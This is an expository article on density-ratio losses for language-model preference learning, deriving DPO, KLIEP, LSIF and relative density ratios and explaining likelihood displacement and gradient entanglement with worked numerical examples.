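# Density-ratio losses for preference learning, and how they weight chosen and rejected responses

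## How models are trained on preferences, and what a density ratio is

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model that can already write fluent text learns which of its possible answers people prefer. Developers gather answers, people or other models label them better or worse, and a loss function (the number that training reduces) turns the labels into changes in the model's parameters. Density-ratio losses are one family of loss functions. They come from a branch of statistics that compares two probability distributions by estimating their density ratio, which is how many times more likely each outcome is under one than under the other. More common losses depend only on the gap between the better answer and the worse one. In practice, the two kinds differ in how strongly they push the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse answer down.

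### Policies, responses and labels

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write it as

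$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y^k \mid x, y^{<k}),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This product is the response's likelihood. It is minute for any response of ordinary length, so researchers mostly work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens. Seen this way, the model is a probability distribution over responses, and the field, borrowing a word from reinforcement learning, calls it a policy.

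Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train another copy, the policy. The two are identical when preference training begins.

Preference data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which the fine-tuned model produces two responses and a human labeller picks one. The one picked is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (for winner and loser). A model can also do the labelling. For example, GPT-4 ranked the answers to the 64,000 prompts in the data used to train Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model from 2023. The labels are relative, so both responses in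 a pair may be excellent or both terrible.

An unpaired label marks a single response as "good" or "bad" without comparing it to another. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, point out that such labels are often easier to collect in bulk, since ordinary use of a product yields them. Discarding the pairings turns paired data into unpaired data. The reverse is harder because the good and bad responses may belong to different prompts.

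### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward objective

Labellers disagree with each other, so a method that learns from pairs needs some account of how a preference arises. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry in *Biometrika*. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, $s(x,y)$, and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference:

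$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

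The Bradley-Terry assumption about people's preferences can be wrong. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that for some preferences a Bradley-Terry fit never converges to the truth, which is why they want a method that doesn't rely on that assumption.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, then adjust the policy to earn high rewards without wandering too far from the reference model:

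$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

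The problem has an exact solution, and a short one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average, over responses from $\pi$, of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence. It isn't one, because it doesn't sum to 1 over responses, but dividing it by its own sum $Z(x)$ repairs that at the cost of a term $-\log Z(x)$, over which $\pi$ has no influence. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match, so the best policy is

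$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply each response's probability by an amount that grows with its reward, and rescale.

### Density ratios

Move $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the left-hand side and the solution becomes a statement about a density ratio, meaning the probability of an outcome under one distribution divided by its probability under another:

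$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The word "density" comes from continuous quantities, but responses are discrete, so the density ratios here are ratios of probabilities. In statistics, density ratios are also called importance weights, which turn an average over samples from one distribution into an average over another. The policy ratio, $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of $r$. The policy ratio is written $r_w$ for the chosen response and $r_l$ for the rejected one.

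Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three responses are possible. The table gives invented reference probabilities and rewards, and the resulting best policy when $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy | Policy ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 2 | 0.846 | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| "Sydney" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.23 | −1.47 |
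| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.62 | −0.47 |

A ratio above 1 means that a response has become more likely than it was under the reference model. The average of the ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, is always 1 because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. A response can therefore become more likely only if others become less likely, which is why the probability of "I don't know" fell despite its decent reward. Each log-ratio equals the reward minus a constant, $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.47 here. The log-ratios of "Canberra" and "Sydney" therefore differ by 2, as their rewards do.

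Higuchi and Suzuki conclude from this algebra that RLHF and its successors have been estimating a density ratio to the reference model indirectly, through a preference model. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the chosen responses as samples from a separate distribution that the policy should imitate. The target is then the ratio between that distribution and the reference model.

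### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to get rid of the reward model. Solving for the reward gives

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

As it stands the formula is no use for training, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), for one pair:

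$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\big).$$

The difference inside the sigmoid is called the margin, and a loss that depends on the two responses only through such a difference is called a margin loss. Kim and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as $\log(1+R)$, where $R = (r_l/r_w)^\beta$, which shows that it depends on the two policy ratios only through their quotient.

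Training then needs no separate reward model and no fresh text from the policy. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO spread quickly through open models and is still used. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 releases that used DPO or a relative of it, though he considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

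### Gradient weights

Training lowers a loss by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the loss changes fastest. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of a log-ratio is simply the gradient of the policy's log-likelihood. For any loss built from $\log r_w$ and $\log r_l$, the chain rule therefore gives one number times the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood, plus another number times the gradient of the rejected response's. The size of each number is that response's gradient weight. For DPO,

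$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta \log r_l - \beta \log r_w\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log r_w - \nabla_\theta \log r_l\Big].$$

One factor stands in front of the whole bracket. With $\beta = 1$ it simplifies to

$$\frac{r_l}{r_w + r_l},$$

and both responses get exactly this weight, with opposite signs. The weight is large when the policy has raised the wrong answer relative to the right one, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that it does real work: when they replaced DPO with a naive version that lacked the factor, the model could degenerate. That is evidence for shrinking the push on pairs the model already gets right. It has no bearing on whether the two responses in a pair should share a weight, because the experiment took the factor away from both.

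Even when a loss weights the chosen and rejected responses equally, their likelihoods can change by different amounts. The two gradients can differ in length, and because both likelihoods depend on the same parameters, a step that lowers one may also lower the other.

### Three states for comparing losses

Three numerical combinations of policy ratios make these formulas easier to compare and cover much of what can happen to a pair. At "start", the policy equals the reference model. In "rejected down", the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its starting probability, while the chosen one is unchanged. In "both down", the chosen response has fallen to a tenth of its starting probability and the rejected one to a hundredth. All three can occur in the Australian example, where "Canberra" is the chosen response and "Sydney" is the rejected one.

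| State | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "I don't know" | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO weight, chosen | DPO weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rejected down | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| both down | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.946 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

DPO gives "rejected down" and "both down" the same loss (0.095, from 0.693 at the start) and the same weights, because the quotient $r_w/r_l$ is 10 in each. A user would notice the difference at once, since the model answers correctly half the time in "rejected down" but says it doesn't know 95% of the time in "both down". Researchers call this kind of fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

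The meaning of "weight" varies across papers because they don't all differentiate the loss with respect to the same quantity. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) takes the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability instead of its log-likelihood, which divides the weight by that probability. In "rejected down", the equal weights of 0.091 then become 0.18 for "Canberra" and 2.3 for "Sydney". The parameter update is the same under both conventions, but the claim that DPO pushes harder on rejected responses is true only when the derivative is taken with respect to probability. Weights on the log-likelihood are easier to compare across losses because they don't depend on how probable a response was to begin with.

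Real training runs reach ratios far more extreme than 0.01. A sequence's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios (*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026), so small changes add up. If each token in a 200-token response loses a fifth of its probability, the log-ratio is about −45 and the policy ratio is about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Hugging Face's model card for zephyr-7b-beta reports $\beta$ times the log-ratio, averaged over an evaluation set. The changes in these values relative to the changes in log-likelihoods imply $\beta = 0.1$. At this value, the mean log-ratios were about −5 for chosen responses and −20 for rejected ones after one pass through the data, and about −45 and −83 after three passes.

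"Both down" therefore understates what happened there. A small $\beta$ keeps DPO's weight from vanishing at such distances. At the final average margin of 3.8, the sigmoid factor is 0.022. With the same ratios and $\beta = 1$, it would have been about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. The model still ranked about 22% of the evaluation pairs wrongly, and for those the factor is above a half. A loss that uses $r$ itself, without a small exponent, needs some other way to handle such magnitudes.

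The chosen and rejected responses share a single weight because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the loss has a separate term for each response, each gets its own weight, which can change independently of the other. Some recent work loosens the symmetry even while keeping the margin. For example, *GAW-PO* (2026) uses DPO's margin but reduces the contribution of rejected tokens when penalising them seems likely to damage good behaviour. Should the two responses be weighted differently, and if so, why?

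## Importance weighting and the direct estimation of ratios, 2000 to 2013

One reason to weight chosen and rejected responses differently comes from statistics. Density-ratio estimators are also fitted to two sets of samples, and they weight the two sets unequally for a reason unrelated to preferences. Statisticians developed them for problems in which the data come from one population and the question is about another.

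### Covariate shift

Suppose 80% of a pollster's sample is under forty, but only half of the population is. If 60% of younger people and 30% of older people support a proposal, the raw sample average is 54%, while the true figure is 45%. The usual remedy is to weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A younger respondent gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an older one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the weighted average is 45%.

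Those weights are density ratios. Write $p$ for the distribution of interest, $q$ for the distribution that produced the samples, and $\rho = p/q$. For any quantity $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[g] = \sum_x p(x)\,g(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[\rho\, g].$$

The same proof works for continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums. It requires $q$ to be positive wherever $p$ is. If the pollster reached nobody over forty, neither weighting nor a larger sample collected the same way could repair the gap. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of ratios between sequences, that such a gap leaves the answer unidentified, which is worse than leaving it noisy.

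In machine learning, this problem arises as covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs differs between training and use but the relation between input and output stays the same. Shimodaira analysed it in 2000 and proposed weighting each training example's log-likelihood by the density ratio. In 2007, *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, listed spam filtering and robot control among the likely cases of covariate shift.

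Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credits Shimodaira with the argument that the weights are unnecessary if the model can express the true relation between input and output. The true parameters then give the best expected log-likelihood at every input, so they remain the best however the inputs are distributed. Weighting matters when the model is too simple to express that relation. For example, the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

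### What large weights cost

If the observations are independent and have the same variance $s^2$, their weighted average has variance $s^2 \sum_i \rho_i^2 / (\sum_i \rho_i)^2$. A plain average of $n$ observations has variance $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}.$$

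Ten observations with a weight of 1 each have an effective sample size of 10. If nine of them instead have a weight of 0.1 and the tenth has a weight of 9.1, the weights still sum to 10, but their squares sum to 82.9, so the effective sample size is 10²/82.9, or about 1.2. The estimate then depends almost entirely on one observation.

This happens even when the weights are exact. In most applications $p$ and $q$ are unknown, so the ratio has to be estimated from samples.

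### Why dividing two estimates works badly

For problems with many dimensions, *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) rejects the obvious approach of estimating both densities and dividing, because dividing by an estimate can magnify the error. For example, if the true densities at some point are 0.01 and 0.001, the ratio is 10. An error of 0.0005 in the numerator changes the ratio to 9.5 or 10.5, while the same error in the denominator changes it to 6.7 or 20. Where the denominator is small, there are also few samples from $q$ to estimate it with.

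The ratio may also be much simpler than either density. In a 2007 experiment, for example, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew 100 points from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions and 1,000 from the same distribution shifted by 1 along the first axis. Each density depends on all $d$ coordinates, but all except the first cancel in the ratio, leaving $e^{x_1 - 1/2}$. As $d$ rose from 1 to 20, the error from dividing two estimated densities increased steeply. Direct estimates of the ratio tended to have smaller errors, provided their settings were well chosen.

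### Three direct estimators

The method they proposed was the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP. If an estimate $\hat\rho$ were correct, $\hat\rho\, q$ would equal $p$, so KLIEP minimises the KL divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat\rho\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log \hat\rho].$$

The first term doesn't involve $\hat\rho$. What remains is to make the average of $\log\hat\rho$ over samples from $p$ as large as possible, and with nothing to hold it back $\hat\rho$ would go to infinity. But $\hat\rho\, q$ has to be a probability distribution, so $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho]$ must equal 1, and this constraint is where the samples from $q$ come in. The constraint can move into the loss:

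$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLIEP}} = \mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log \hat\rho].$$

If we multiply $\hat\rho$ by a constant $c$, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is $c\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho] - \log c$, which is smallest when $c\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho] = 1$. Any model that can rescale its output therefore satisfies the constraint at the minimum.

KLIEP also included a procedure for choosing its settings, which holds out some of the samples from $p$ and picks the settings that give them the highest average $\log\hat\rho$. Kernel mean matching, an earlier direct method, had no such procedure. On nine benchmark datasets with artificial covariate shift, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared the prediction errors of models trained with various weights, setting the error without weights to 1. KLIEP averaged 0.94 and division of densities averaged 1.07, which is worse than ignoring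 the shift. Logistic classification, the third method below, averaged 1.06. KLIEP's gain is modest, its inventors ran the test, and division beat it on one of the nine datasets.

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama introduced least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) in 2009. It starts from the squared error of the estimate, averaged over $q$:

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q\big[(\hat\rho - \rho)^2\big] = \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho\,\rho] + \text{constant}.$$

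The middle term contains the unknown $\rho$, which looks fatal. But the identity from the polling example, read from right to left, says that $\mathbb{E}_q[\rho\,\hat\rho] = \mathbb{E}_p[\hat\rho]$, and that is an average anyone can compute from samples. So

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSIF}} = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho^2] - \mathbb{E}_p[\hat\rho].$$

When $\hat\rho$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, this loss is quadratic in the weights, so solving a system of linear equations minimizes it without iterative training. This solution can produce negative ratios, which users set to zero.

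Logistic classification is older than both. Label the samples from $p$ as one class and those from $q$ as the other, then train a classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sample at $x$ came from $p$ as

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} = \frac{\rho(x)}{1+\rho(x)},$$

so the density ratio is just the classifier's odds. With $n_p$ samples from $p$ and $n_q$ from $q$, the odds need multiplying by $n_q/n_p$. Writing the classifier's probability as $\hat\rho/(1+\hat\rho)$ in the usual log loss, with the two classes counted equally, gives

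$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logistic}} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1+\hat\rho)] + \mathbb{E}_p[\log(1+1/\hat\rho)].$$

Any classification software can be used to estimate the ratio. Qin proved in 1998 that if the logistic model has the correct form, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance in large samples than logistic regression. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori add that real models seldom have the correct form, and that KLIEP's approach is preferable when they don't. In numerical experiments by Awaya and colleagues, cited in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025), classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the two samples differed in size or barely overlapped.

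### The Bregman expansion

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that these are all one estimator with different convex functions plugged in. Take a strictly convex function $f$ and draw its tangent at the estimate $\hat t$. The Bregman divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at the true value $t$:

$$B_f(t \,\|\, \hat t) = f(t) - f(\hat t) - f'(\hat t)(t - \hat t).$$

It is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. With $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$ it is half the squared error. Put the true and estimated density ratios in place of $t$ and $\hat t$, and average over $q$:

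$$\mathbb{E}_q[f(\rho)] - \mathbb{E}_q[f(\hat\rho)] - \mathbb{E}_q[f'(\hat\rho)\,\rho] + \mathbb{E}_q[f'(\hat\rho)\,\hat\rho].$$

The first term is a constant. In the third, the trick from LSIF works for any $f$, since $\mathbb{E}_q[\rho\, f'(\hat\rho)] = \mathbb{E}_p[f'(\hat\rho)]$. This leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_q\big[f'(\hat\rho)\,\hat\rho - f(\hat\rho)\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\big[f'(\hat\rho)\big].$$

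The loss no longer contains the unknown ratio. It consists of an average over samples from the denominator distribution $q$ and an average over samples from the numerator distribution $p$. The table shows how each estimator treats a single sample, leaving out constants. Each gradient weight is the size of that term's derivative with respect to $\log\hat\rho$.

| Estimator | $f(t)$ | Term, sample from $q$ | Term, sample from $p$ | Weight, $q$ | Weight, $p$ |
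|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | $(t-1)^2/2$ | $\hat\rho^2/2$ | $-\hat\rho$ | $\hat\rho^2$ | $\hat\rho$ |
| KLIEP | $t\log t - t$ | $\hat\rho$ | $-\log\hat\rho$ | $\hat\rho$ | $1$ |
| Logistic | $t\log t - (1+t)\log(1+t)$ | $\log(1+\hat\rho)$ | $\log(1+1/\hat\rho)$ | $\hat\rho/(1+\hat\rho)$ | $1/(1+\hat\rho)$ |

In every row, the weight for a sample from $q$ is $\hat\rho$ times the weight for a sample from $p$ at the same point. This holds for any $f$, because the two weights are $\hat\rho^2 f''(\hat\rho)$ and $\hat\rho f''(\hat\rho)$. Samples from $p$ push the estimate up and samples from $q$ push it down. Where the true ratio is 5, samples from $p$ are five times as common as samples from $q$, so the estimate can settle at 5 only if each downward push is five times as strong as each upward one. With equal weights, the estimate would rise without limit wherever $p$ exceeds $q$ and fall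 to zero wherever $q$ exceeds $p$.

The unequal weights therefore come from the estimator's task. The choice of $f$ changes how strongly the loss acts on large and small ratios, but not the relation between the two weights at a given point.

During training, the estimate tends to rise at samples from $p$ and fall at samples from $q$, and the weights diverge. Suppose the estimate is 3 at one sample from $p$ and 0.1 at one from $q$. KLIEP weights these samples 1 and 0.1, LSIF 3 and 0.01, and the logistic loss 0.25 and 0.091. Preference-learning papers from 2025 onwards turn such estimators into losses for policies, but they disagree on which responses belong in the numerator of the ratio and which in the denominator. Higuchi and Suzuki, for instance, put the good responses in the denominator.

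Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori also used the framework to make a new estimator, with $f(t) = (t^{1+\lambda} - t)/\lambda$ for a positive $\lambda$. It equals LSIF up to a constant factor at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches KLIEP as $\lambda$ approaches 0. They intended it to be robust to outliers, and its weights may explain how. KLIEP gives every sample from $p$ a weight of 1, whereas the new estimator with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a weight of 0.15 to an outlier where the estimated ratio is 0.01. Kim and colleagues later adapted the same family to preference pairs.

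With unlimited data and a model that can express the true ratio, every choice of $f$ leads to the same answer. But a flexible model can overfit finite data because the terms $-\hat\rho$ and $-\log\hat\rho$ have no lower bound. A neural network can make the ratio enormous at its samples from $p$, keep it small at those from $q$, and drive the loss towards minus infinity while learning nothing useful. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2021) named this kind of overfitting "train-loss hacking" and proposed a correction. The problem was less of a concern in 2009, because the models then in use were mostly sums of a few hundred smooth, bump-shaped functions.

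### The relative density ratio

A density ratio can be hard to estimate because it is very large. In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (preprint 2011, journal version 2013), Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues used LSIF to measure how far apart two distributions are, and found that the error bound grows with the largest value of the true ratio. The ratio may have no largest value, as with two normal distributions that have the same spread and means half a unit apart.

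Their remedy was to mix some of the numerator into the denominator. For $0 \le \alpha < 1$, the relative density ratio is

$$\rho_\alpha = \frac{p}{\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q} = \frac{1}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)/\rho},$$

which never exceeds $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is positive. Take densities of 0.5 and 0.001. The plain ratio is 500. With an equal mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) the relative ratio is 0.5/0.2505, or about 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 9.8.

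*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* points out that the relative density ratio with an equal mixture is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. This is twice the probability that a logistic classifier estimates from equal numbers of samples from the two distributions.

Estimating it by least squares takes one extra term. The squared error, now averaged over the mixture, expands to

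$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\rho_\alpha^2] + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\hat\rho_\alpha^2] - \mathbb{E}_p[\hat\rho_\alpha].$$

Samples from $p$ now push the estimate both up and down. Their net weight is $\hat\rho_\alpha(1 - \alpha\hat\rho_\alpha)$, which falls to zero when the estimate reaches the cap of $1/\alpha$. Under plain LSIF, these samples push the estimate up more strongly as it rises. The cap was used again in 2026 to keep policy training stable.

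The drawback of the relative ratio, as Chen and colleagues observe, is that the mixture in its denominator makes it a different quantity from the plain ratio. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the relative ratio is about 1 everywhere, which makes it very easy to estimate but uninformative. Large plain ratios also become almost indistinguishable as the relative ratio nears its cap. With an equal mixture, 500 becomes 1.996 and 50,000 becomes 1.99996. The formula can be inverted to recover the plain ratio, but this magnifies small errors, so an estimate of 1.99 instead of 1.996 would give 199 instead of 500. This mattered little to Yamada and colleagues, who wanted to detect outliers and test whether two samples came from the same distribution.

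Huge ratios are normal for text because small changes per token compound. Making every token of a 500-token response 1% more likely multiplies the response's probability by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. Even changes that cancel out on average can make importance weights vary widely. Chen and colleagues show that if the steps are independent, the average squared weight is the single-step value raised to the power of the length. If each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the single-step value is 1.01, so the average squared weight after 500 tokens is about 145. Since the weights average 1, a thousand such responses are about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. A relative ratio with an equal mixture would keep every weight below 2, but it would barely distinguish a response whose tokens each became 1% more likely from one whose tokens each became 2% more likely. The plain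 ratios are about 145 and 20,000, while the relative ones are 1.986 and 1.9999.

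## Margin losses and the fall of the chosen response's likelihood, 2023 and 2024

A density-ratio estimator fixes the overall level of the ratio. If the estimates average 1, for example, doubling all of them raises the KLIEP loss. A margin loss does not fix the level, because adding the same number to both log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged. This is why DPO gives "rejected down" and "both down" the same loss. With $\beta = 1$ and both log-ratios at 0, raising the chosen response's log-ratio by 1 lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.313. Lowering the rejected response's log-ratio by 1 has the same effect, and so does lowering the chosen one by 9 and the rejected one by 10.

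Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use the term under-specification for a margin loss's failure to specify how each response's likelihood should change. The rejected response may become more likely, which is bad if it is unsafe, or the chosen one may become less likely. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood matters most when the model ought to produce that response, as with a human's solution to a maths problem or the output of a much stronger model. When both responses come from a model still in training, as in the original RLHF recipe, it's less clear that either should become more likely.

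In practice, the chosen response's likelihood often falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and cited six earlier papers that observed it. They say it occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. The invariance explains why a margin loss permits displacement, but not why it happens.

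### Does DPO push harder on the rejected response?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, looked for the cause in the loss itself. They differentiated it with respect to the two policy ratios and compared the sizes of the results:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial r_w}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial r_l}\right| = \frac{r_l}{r_w}.$$

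In the "rejected down" state, a small change in $r_l$ moves the loss ten times as much as an equal change in $r_w$. The paper concludes that a model trained with DPO learns what to avoid faster than it learns what to write.

As in *Rethinking DPO*, the imbalance comes from the choice of variable and disappears in the derivatives with respect to log-likelihoods. Even with that choice, the argument doesn't explain why the chosen response's likelihood falls. The derivative with respect to $r_w$ is always negative, so if the two ratios could move independently, that likelihood would rise slowly and never fall. The paper has no experiments, but it informally suggests that the two gradients partly cancel when the responses are similar, which turns out to be the more useful idea.

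### Gradient entanglement

The ratios can't move independently because they depend on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods. One step of DPO moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times the shared gradient weight. For a small step, the change in a log-likelihood is the inner product of its gradient with the step, so

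$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The margin therefore grows as intended. But the chosen response falls whenever

$$g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2.$$

Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". A two-parameter model is enough to show the three possible outcomes. The changes below are in units of $C$.

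| $g_w$ | $g_l$ | $\|g_w\|^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 2) | 5 | 8 | 13 | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| (3, 2) | (2, 1) | 13 | 8 | 5 | +5 | +3 | +2 |

The inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the chosen response's likelihood can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer.

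If the loss gives the responses separate weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$, the chosen response's likelihood rises when $g_w \cdot g_l < (d_w/d_l)\|g_w\|^2$ and the rejected response's likelihood falls when $g_w \cdot g_l < (d_l/d_w)\|g_l\|^2$. In the second row of the table, both happen only if $d_w/d_l$ is between 1.6 and 1.625. This range always contains the ratio of the gradients' lengths, $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.61 here, so Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length. This reason for unequal weights is unrelated to estimating a density ratio, and the weights depend on the gradients' geometry. Weights computed from $r_w$ and $r_l$ alone may have a ratio outside the range.

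The main experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. DPO tended to lower the log-likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses, with the rejected one falling further. SimPO and IPO, two other margin losses, had the same effect on the per-token average log-likelihoods. Losses with an added term that rewards the chosen response's likelihood consistently raised that likelihood.

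### Shared tokens

Yuan and colleagues argue that the two gradients point the same way because the responses share tokens. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is identical except that it begins with "Negative". At the first token, the loss raises the probability of "Positive" and lowers that of "Negative" in the same context, as it should. After that, it raises the probability of each word when it follows "Positive" and lowers the probability of the same word when it follows "Negative".

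The two pushes don't cancel if the model assigns a word a higher probability in one context than in the other. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the net push is downward.

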